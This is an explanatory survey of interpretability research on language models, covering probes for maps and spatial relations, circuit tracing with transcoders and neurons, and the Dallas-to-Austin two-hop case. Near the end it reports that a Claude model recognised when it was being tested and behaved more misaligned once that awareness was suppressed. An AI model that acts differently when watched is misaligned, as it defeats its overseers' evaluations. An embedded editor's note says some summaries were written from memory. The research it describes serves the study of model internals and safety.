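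The static map partly reflects recognisable regional vocabulary. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". The same method also works for emotions. Averaged word vectors matched stories to the correct emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, although the stories never named the emotion.

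Some limits of the comparison favour the article vectors and others favour the language models. The article vectors come with the correct identity of each place, which a language model has to infer, and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of many of the names. But averaging discards word order, so it probably understates what word associations can do. The largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of Gurnee and Tegmark's largest, and static vectors cannot be compared with a model's behaviour under intervention. His results support his conclusion that accurate decoding of new names fits both explanations. He does not conclude that language models lack world models.

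### Why word counts produce circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word associations should contain such maps. Their starting point is a table that records how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

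Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Static embedding methods such as word2vec in effect learn the strongest patterns in this table.

Take the twelve months, and suppose that M depends only on how far apart two months are. January and February then go together as strongly as July and August. Under this condition the strongest patterns are a cosine and a sine wave that complete one cycle a year. If January is month 0, month m gets coordinates proportional to

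(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

which puts January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The months form a circle, although the method received nothing except counts of word pairs. Weaker patterns complete two, three or more cycles a year and add ripples to the circle. Historical years, which do not wrap around, form an open curve instead. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

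The theory also accounts for the success of linear probes. A probe can approximate a coordinate by adding up a few of the slow waves, and the squared error falls roughly as

r^(−1/D)

where r is the number of components the probe uses and D is the number of dimensions, 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Doubling the components halves the error for dates, while a map needs four times as many for the same gain.

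Karkada and colleagues then deleted every entry of the table that pairs one month with another. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. (The researchers left out "May", which is also a common verb.) The circle survived because the season affects how often many other words occur with each month. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Removing the few entries between months therefore barely changes the strongest patterns in the table.

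This result makes the choice between "word statistics" and "a map" less clear-cut. People write about skiing in winter, so word counts have the shape of the calendar, and a model that compresses those counts will acquire the same shape. Such structure therefore arises easily, and finding it is little evidence that later layers use it. The proofs cover only static embeddings. In a language model, the layout can also depend on context. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

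*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signals of both date and place, but longitude appears to be encoded nonlinearly. The paper also suggests that changes in grammar over time might instead explain the date signal. The signal survived the paper's controls, but only in preliminary tests.

### Telling the improbable from the impossible

Knowledge of the world includes what can happen as well as where things are. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, and chilling it with snow is improbable. Chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable because it makes no sense.

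The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in category but otherwise match closely. Each direction is the average difference between the paired sentences' activations at the final full stop. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along the direction. They computed the directions from sentences in *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) and tested them on three other collections. The impossible sentences in *Shades of Zero* describe events that break laws of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer. One of the test collections instead has biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings.

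In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence. Results for smaller models were mixed. *Shades of Zero* had found that sentence probabilities also separate the four categories, but it compared whole groups of sentences. Probabilities can differ on average and still give the wrong answer for many individual pairs, since they also depend on word choice and length.

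Some test pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Averaged word vectors are identical for the two sentences, so they can do no better than chance. Lepori and colleagues report that their directions kept their advantage on the deliberately difficult pairs, so the simplest form of the word-association explanation fails here. A richer form remains possible, because a model could learn from text that the subject of "bought" is nearly always a person. Lepori and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why models separate inconceivable sentences from the others first.

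Finer distinctions appear in larger models, in later layers, and later in training. Models first separate out inconceivable sentences, then distinguish probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle to tell the improbable from the impossible.

The directions also predict disagreement among people. Lepori and colleagues measured each sentence along three directions and fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many people would call the event possible. These are some of their examples, using Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters:

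| Someone is about to... | People who say "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The comparison slightly favors the directions, because they provide three numbers for each sentence instead of the single number that its probability provides. But three random directions, or three general-purpose ones, also predicted people's answers less well than these directions did.

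What the directions represent is less certain. The direction separating impossible from inconceivable sentences tracks how easy a sentence is to imagine and whether it mentions physical objects. Lepori and colleagues take this as a hint that people use imagination to make the same distinction. But the direction may simply track concreteness, because the inconceivable sentences used to derive it were made by putting an abstract noun where a concrete one belongs, as in baking a cake "inside a sigh". The only evidence that models use these directions is a preliminary experiment in steering the text they generate.

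### Who has the key

For described situations, Gurnee and Tegmark cite *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which they say showed that a linear readout can recover an entity's changing properties and relations at different points in a text. When a story has several entities, the model must also record which property belongs to which entity, a problem called binding.

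If the final activation for "Ann has the key and Bob has the lamp" were just the sum of directions for Ann, Bob, key and lamp, it would be the same for "Ann has the lamp and Bob has the key". Probes could detect all four and still not show who has the key.

A model that reads that Ann has the key and Bob has the lamp could keep track of this in at least two ways. Attention could copy the owner's name into the residual stream at the object, so that the activation at "key" also contains "Ann". Or the model could give "Ann" and "key" one shared label and "Bob" and "lamp" another, then match labels when asked a question. An intervention can tell these apart. If the model uses shared labels, swapping the labels of the two objects should give Ann the lamp and Bob the key, even if neither object's activation contains a name. A convincing edit should change the answers to both "Who has the key?"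 and "What does Bob have?"

Models need an extra layer of binding to follow stories about beliefs. If Bob takes the key from a drawer while Ann is asleep, the model has to track the key's real location separately from the place where Ann will look for it.

### Three objects changing places

Situations also change as a text goes on. Lepori and colleagues cite Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, among the evidence that language models can encode the state of simplified worlds. Permutations, or rearrangements of a fixed set of objects, are a convenient case because every step has an exact answer. Suppose a coin, a button and a ring lie in a row:

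| Step | Exchange | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | coin, button, ring |
| 1 | first and second | button, coin, ring |
| 2 | second and third | button, ring, coin |
| 3 | first and third | coin, ring, button |
| 4 | second and third | coin, button, ring |

The obvious method updates the order after every exchange, which takes one step per exchange. A transformer has too few layers to do this for a long list of exchanges, as with Othello moves, but it could combine neighbouring exchanges in parallel. Exchanges 1 and 2 together move the first object to third place, the second to first and the third to second. Exchanges 3 and 4 together do the reverse, so the combined result is that every object ends up where it started. Four exchanges take two rounds this way, and about a thousand take ten.

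A model could also take a shortcut and track only whether the number of exchanges is even or odd. Three of the six possible orders can occur after an even number of exchanges, and the other three after an odd number, so this shortcut rules out half the orders but leaves the model to guess among the rest. Examining the model's internals could show which method it uses. For example, a model that works in parallel has to compute the combined effect of exchanges 3 and 4 separately from the others, which a model that updates step by step never has to do.

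### Above, below, left and right

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama-3.2 model on short prompts that place objects relative to one another, for example a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. The prompts covered 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. By itself, this is weak evidence of a world model, because the prompt states the relation in words.

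They therefore tested whether the directions had the same relationships as directions in space. "Above" should be the opposite of "below", and "above" plus "right" should give "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activation space, this was only partly true. On a scale where 1 means exact opposites, left and right scored 0.96 in layer 24, above and below 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. The sums of two relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the matching diagonals.

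After Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to their three main dimensions, the opposites all scored at least 0.97 and the diagonals averaged 0.99. The model's spatial information may lie in these three dimensions, with the others used for something else. But the reduction also discards whatever doesn't fit in three dimensions, so the method is partly responsible for how neat the result looks.

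To test whether the model uses its directions for spatial relations, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the activation just before the model answered where an object was. The answer changed to the matching relation in 74.3% of 600 cases. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and only 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but this does not explain the result for "behind".

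Even the successful edits may only have made the word "above" more likely, because the test counted any answer containing the right word as correct. An edit could pass without changing the cup's position in the model's representation, or affecting how the model represents the cup at all. A stronger test would ask a question whose answer depends on the new arrangement but doesn't contain the relation word, such as which object would get wet first in the rain.

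### A grid learned from the prompt

In the last kind of case, neither training nor the prompt states the structure, so the model has to infer it from a sequence. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work by Park and colleagues and placed 36 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "car", at random on a 6 × 6 grid. They prompted Gemma-2 27B with a random walk on the grid of up to 1,024 tokens, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. They never showed the model the grid itself.

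Early in the walk, the model gave similar scores to the current word's neighbours and to other words, but late in the walk it gave clearly higher scores to the neighbours. The test steps came from short walks that had not appeared in the prompt, and including such a walk earlier made almost no difference, so the model was not just copying a remembered passage.

The model may still have stored pairs of adjacent words. The grid has 60 connections, so a walk of about a thousand steps crosses each one around 17 times on average. A model that stored only which words had followed "apple" would predict the right neighbours without representing rows, columns or distances.

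Hosseini and colleagues also measured the path that activations follow from token to token. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three activations in a row, the path bends by the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. A straighter path should make the next step easier to predict. In the middle layers, the path became straighter as the walk grew longer, and across five context lengths, straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of the true neighbours. But two measures that both rise with length will usually correlate strongly across five points, so this does not establish that the straighter path causes the better predictions.

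A grid-like arrangement of the activations would not be conclusive either, because in a random walk, words close together on the grid also occur close together in the text. Karkada and colleagues derive maps from pair counts under this condition. To show that the model uses the grid, one would have to move a word to a different place in that arrangement and find that the model now expects its new neighbours.

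## What a circuit is and how one is traced

Most of the experiments so far concern a single representation, such as that of a disc on a board or the location of a city. They don't show how the model computes that representation or which steps lead from it to the next token. The Sudoku study, however, traced one kind of placement from the clues to the output. Researchers call the components and connections in such an account a circuit.

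We can picture a forward pass as a graph, with a node for every component at every token position and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that carries out an identifiable computation. Its nodes can be whole attention heads, single MLP neurons or learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since it may matter at one and not at the other.

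### Three standards for a circuit

A proposed circuit is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit, using averages instead of zeros, and then run the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, judged a circuit by three standards:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs the task about as well as the whole model.
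- Completeness: the circuit includes everything in the model that contributes to the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no components that make no difference.

Arora and colleagues give formulas for the first two. Let m be a measure of performance, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. M is the whole model, C the circuit alone, M∖C the model without the circuit, and ∅ the model with every node ablated. Then

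faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the whole model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 0.85, completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because the model without it should score no better than the fully ablated one.

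Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of completeness: if you remove any set of components K from both the circuit and the whole model, the two should still perform alike. For the circuit to be minimal, every component in it must have some set K such that, once K is removed, removing the component too clearly changes performance. They included K in this test because a component with a backup seems useless until the backup is also removed.

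### A sentence with two names

The circuit that Wang and colleagues tested this way became the standard early example. It is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences of this type, the logit of the correct name is on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

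Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a form of activation patching that changes only the path between two chosen components. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven groups by function.

First, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has already appeared. Two other groups of heads produce the same signal in two steps. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" into the position of the next word, "went". Induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went" because it followed the same name earlier.

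S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and move the signal to the final "to". There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". These heads would otherwise attend to both names, but now they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The model therefore finds the recipient by elimination, and this account doesn't require it to represent who is giving a drink to whom.

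The last two groups are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Backup name movers do little in normal operation, but when Wang and colleagues removed the three main name movers, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only about 5%. A researcher who relied on ablation alone might have concluded that the main heads hardly mattered.

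The circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, but the test was narrow. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running, and they replaced the output of each ablated head with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The ablated heads therefore still carried the information that a name should come next, and lost only what distinguishes one name from the other. The circuit also fell short on completeness, which requires it to match the model when the same heads are removed from both. It has about 67 million possible subsets, too many to try, but a search for bad cases found one whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the model's original logit difference.

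### Replacing the MLPs with features

Attention heads are large components, and a circuit made only of heads leaves out what the MLPs compute. Researchers long avoided building circuits from single MLP neurons because they expected superposition to make most neurons unreadable. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead rebuilds the MLPs from learned features and produces an attribution graph for one prompt at a time.

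They begin by training transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input x as an MLP and learns to produce the same output by way of a much longer list of features f:

f = σ(W₁x + b)

output ≈ W₂f

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training penalises the difference from the real MLP's output and the number of active features, so only a few features describe any one token. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A signal that several layers in a row merely strengthen therefore appears in the graph once instead of once per layer.

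Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, which on its own only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer model that Anthropic trained for research, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy. They run the original model and save three things: where each attention head attended, the rescaling factors, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's. They hold the first two fixed and add the third back as error terms. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt. With attention and rescaling frozen, the influence of one feature on another is also linear, apart from the receiving feature's own cut-off at zero. The strength of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

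edge = a(s) × w(s, t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s, t) is the effective weight, found by multiplying the weights along every path that leads from s to t and adding up the results.

Such a graph can have thousands of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by removing nodes and edges with little direct or indirect influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained influence. They then label the remaining features based on the texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". The graph describes the replacement model, not the original, so they test it on the original by suppressing or strengthening a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

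### A graph of three features

Suppose a model completes the prompt "The chemical symbol for gold is" with "Au". In an invented graph for this prompt, one feature represents gold and is active at strength 4 on the word "gold". A second feature represents chemical symbols and is active at strength 3. A third feature, on the final word "is", promotes the output "Au".

The effective weight from the gold feature to the "Au" feature includes the frozen attention. If a head at "is" gives half its attention to "gold", and what it copies from the gold feature would add 1 to the "Au" feature per unit at full attention, the effective weight is 0.5. The edge is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. The full list is:

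| Source | Target | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | "Au" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Chemical symbol | "Au" feature | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Error terms | "Au" feature | | 0.5 |
| "Au" feature | "Au" logit | 4 × 1.5 | 6 |
| Gold | "Au" logit | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |
| Error terms | "Au" logit | | 0.5 |

The "Au" feature also has a constant of −1.5, so its activation is 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 4. The logit is 6 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5.

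To prune the graph, one can express each incoming edge as a share of the node's total input. The "Au" feature supplies 6/7.5, or 80%, of the logit. The chemical-symbol feature supplies 3/5.5, or 55%, of the input to the "Au" feature, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.55, or about 44%, of the logit. The gold feature contributes about 42% through its two routes combined, and the error terms account for the remaining 14%. A researcher would keep all three features but would have no description of what the error terms represent.

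The graph can also be used to predict the effect of removing a feature. Without the chemical-symbol feature, the "Au" feature should drop to 1 and the logit to 3, a fall of 4.5. Without the gold feature, the logit should fall by 4. If both are missing, the "Au" feature's total is −1, but a feature cannot go below zero, so it switches off. The logit then falls by 7, rather than by 8.5, the sum of the two separate falls. Calculations from a graph drawn for one prompt are reliable only while the same features stay active, which is one reason large interventions can have effects that the graph did not predict.

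### What the graph leaves out

The error terms are chosen to make the replacement match the original model, so an exact match on the prompt is not evidence that the features are right. A graph in which most of the influence comes from error terms explains very little. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that a graph of active features misses cases where it matters that a feature was inactive, for instance because another feature suppressed it.

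Freezing attention is a larger limitation, because the graph shows that a head copied information from "gold" to "is" but not why the head attended to "gold". In the sentence about Mary and John, S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so a graph with frozen attention would include the path from "Mary" to the output but omit the mechanism that selected Mary over John. The method suits tasks in which MLPs do most of the computation, using information that attention has already moved to the right position.

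*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even in those cases, according to the paper, a graph captures only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples, including the one in which the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, are successes chosen from a larger number of attempts. They can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

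### The right output from the wrong computation

A transcoder learns to match an MLP's outputs with as few active features as possible, and nothing in its training requires it to get them the same way. An Anthropic research note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), demonstrates the problem with a small network that computes absolute values. Such a network can treat each input separately, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative:

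|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When one particular data point occurred often in training, the transcoder learned a feature just for that point.

Suppose the network has three inputs and the point is (1, 1, 1). An accurate description needs three active features, one for each input. A single feature that means "this is the point (1, 1, 1)" produces the same output on its own, so the penalty on active features favours it. An attribution graph would then suggest that the network recognises a memorised case, when it actually does three small calculations side by side. The error terms would not reveal the mistake, because the output is exactly right. Changing only the first input to 2 would reveal it, because the network's first output doubles while the other two stay the same, which a single all-or-nothing feature cannot explain.

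This matters for the dispute about reasoning because the two descriptions differ on whether the network memorises or calculates. The opposite error can also occur, if a transcoder finds tidy intermediate features where the model's process is messier.

Even a circuit made from a network's real components may not be the only one that fits the network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check the possible explanations exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could fit several logical descriptions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

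A made-up network with four hidden units illustrates the first of these. It has to say whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on:

| Unit | Active when |
|---|---|
| h₁ | a or b is on |
| h₂ | both are on |
| h₃ | only a is on |
| h₄ | only b is on |

The network answers "yes" if (h₁ − h₂) + (h₃ + h₄) is more than 0.5. With h₃ and h₄ set to zero, the first pair gives the right answer every time by checking that at least one switch is on and then ruling out the case where both are. With h₁ and h₂ set to zero, the second pair also does, by checking each switch separately. Both pairs are perfectly faithful, and neither works with a unit removed, so researchers who found different pairs would report different algorithms.

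By the completeness criterion, neither pair can be the whole circuit, because the network still works when either one is removed. All four units together meet Wang and colleagues' version of minimality, because each unit matters once the other pair is gone. But completeness does not distinguish between two logical descriptions of the same four units. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Dropping the uniqueness requirement would be odd for a claim that a model takes a particular intermediate step, since the rival explanations may disagree about that step.

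### Tracing in ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid the first problem by not using transcoders. Their nodes are the MLP's own neurons, so there is no error term and no substitute that could differ from the model. Neurons had seemed poorly suited to circuits in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers used the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead use the values inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix. The function acts on each value separately, which makes individual values more likely to be meaningful. Circuits built from these values were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output vector.

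They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the grammatical number of the subject or verb. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the effect that a small change in the neuron would have on the logit difference. They computed that effect in a version of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen, then tested the resulting circuits in the original model on 40 new pairs.

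About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This circuit is about as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. However, subject-verb agreement is a simple task with rigid sentence templates, and the comparison does not include the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used. The method also freezes attention when computing scores, so it too cannot explain how attention patterns form.

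If single neurons work this well, superposition may be less of an obstacle than the field assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* cautions that the 90% and 1.7% figures measure different things, and Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on where one sets the threshold for "one job".

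*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. These results show that neurons are useful, but not that a list of neuron labels would explain how a model reaches an answer.

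### Automatic descriptions and predicted mistakes

Someone still has to work out what the nodes in a graph do. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. For each neuron, it computes how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, it sets their similarity to zero, because steering them together would cancel their effects.

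One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the contributions from the description alone. On questions about state capitals, including the Dallas example, the average correlation between predicted and true input contributions was 0.774 for automatic descriptions and 0.779 for human ones. For output contributions, it was 0.812 for automatic descriptions and 0.648 for human ones. The system writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the best score, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes only one. On the inputs to the group that promotes "Austin", the automatic description scored 0.437 and the human one 0.665.

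The same work weakens the case for labelling features by the few words around where they activate, a common method. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

A graph can also be useful without labels. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of a Llama model with transcoders and made an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. The researchers trained a classifier on properties of the graphs to predict whether a step was correct, and it outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities or raw activations. The patterns that indicated errors differed between kinds of task. In one arithmetic case, suppressing a multiplication feature that had become active too early corrected the answer. This result is better evidence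 of a cause than the classifier's accuracy.

### Two teams change their priorities

The field originally aimed to explain whole networks this way. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that this was no longer its main focus. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks with a clear result.

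The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 on it, mostly improving the trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, without learning how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from trying practical tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The team does not rule out that the more ambitious goal could succeed with time, and does not ask others to stop pursuing it.

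Their leading example of the new approach uses a direction in a model's activations rather than a circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was also good at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team previously aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that investigating real incidents often means working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that written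 reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: The supplied pages did not include Wang et al. 2022, Ameisen et al. 2025, the Toy Model note, Méloux et al. 2025 or Zhao et al. 2025, and the Lindsey et al. 2025 page held only its title. What the section says of these works is from memory and needs checking against the originals. -->

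## Linking two facts without writing the intermediate step

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would answer by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires two linked facts, and they call Texas, which links them, the bridge entity. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "Texas", so if the model used Texas as an intermediate step, it did so in its activations.

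We can't tell from the correct answer whether the model represented Texas as an intermediate step. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so a model could learn to associate the two cities directly. It could also use both routes, with each adding to the score for "Austin".

A researcher can test this by replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California while leaving "Dallas" in the prompt. The table shows the expected scores for an invented model in which "Austin" starts at 7:

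| Route to the answer | "Austin" after the swap | "Sacramento" after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Through Texas only | 0 | 7 |
| Directly from Dallas only | 7 | 0 |
| Both, with 5 through Texas and 2 directly | 2 | 5 |

The answer changes to "Sacramento" even when a direct association supplies 2 of the 7 points, so this result would not rule out a direct association. The answer also depends on the strength of the edit. If the direct route supplied 4 points and the route through Texas supplied 3, the answer after the swap would still be "Austin", by 4 to 3. Inserting California at twice the normal strength would change it to "Sacramento", by 6 to 4.

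### Swapping the state in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They found groups of features for Dallas, Texas and the word "capital", and others that promote saying a capital and saying "Austin". The Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with the "capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes two steps here, but that it also uses "shortcut" reasoning that leads to "Austin" without the intermediate step.

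They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for saying "Austin", but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states instead. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. The model therefore works out which place the question is about separately from what kind of answer it needs. But these results do not distinguish the chain from the shortcut, because both start from Dallas.

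Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also tried features for other places, and when the place was not a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a mechanism for state capitals.

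The answer "Sacramento" shows that a representation of a state, partway through the computation, can determine which capital the model names. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses a representation of Texas to reach "Austin", because the inserted California features might have triggered a search for a capital that the original answer didn't need. The attribution graph provides some of the missing evidence, since the Texas features were already active and contributing to "Austin" before the intervention.

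Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. During an intervention, Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer have to match the direct effects in the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not redraw the groups to suit the results.

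### The same steps in single neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for these steps in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons with a substantial influence on the five highest-scoring next tokens. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups found in Claude:

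| Group | Neurons | Layers (numbered 0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say "Austin" | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The Dallas neurons come first, then the Texas ones, then the "Austin" ones, which is the order a chain would require. The researchers chose 23 neurons out of 257 partly because their descriptions made sense, so the match with Claude is less surprising than it looks. The labels are also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas, so it may already carry information about the state. One "Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

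To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "State", this changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. This result usefully adds to the swap in Claude because the intervention leaves both Dallas and the request for a capital in place. If the direct association were strong enough by itself, the answer should have stayed "Austin".

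But a large negative multiplier can exaggerate a group's importance. If a group normally adds 1 point to the score for "Austin", multiplying its activations by −4 makes it subtract 4 points. That 5-point drop might change the answer even though the group had contributed little.

Arora and colleagues also ran a milder test on all 50 questions. They took one neuron in layer 23 from the "say a capital" group and multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, so they never reversed its sign. For most questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". They take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in its activations. A chain that stops halfway would produce "Texas", but a model without a chain might too, since the prompt mentions both a state and Dallas, and "Texas" is an obvious word to follow them.

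In *ADAG*, the automated version of this analysis, Arora and colleagues found that the Texas group affected the likely answers so regularly that a language model given only a short description of the group predicted its contributions with a correlation of 0.997. They also describe the circuits in Llama and in two closed models, one of them Claude 3.5 Haiku, as very similar. Because the studies of Claude used transcoders and those of Llama used neurons, this similarity makes it less likely that the chain comes from one tracing method. All of these studies used the same kind of question about very familiar facts.

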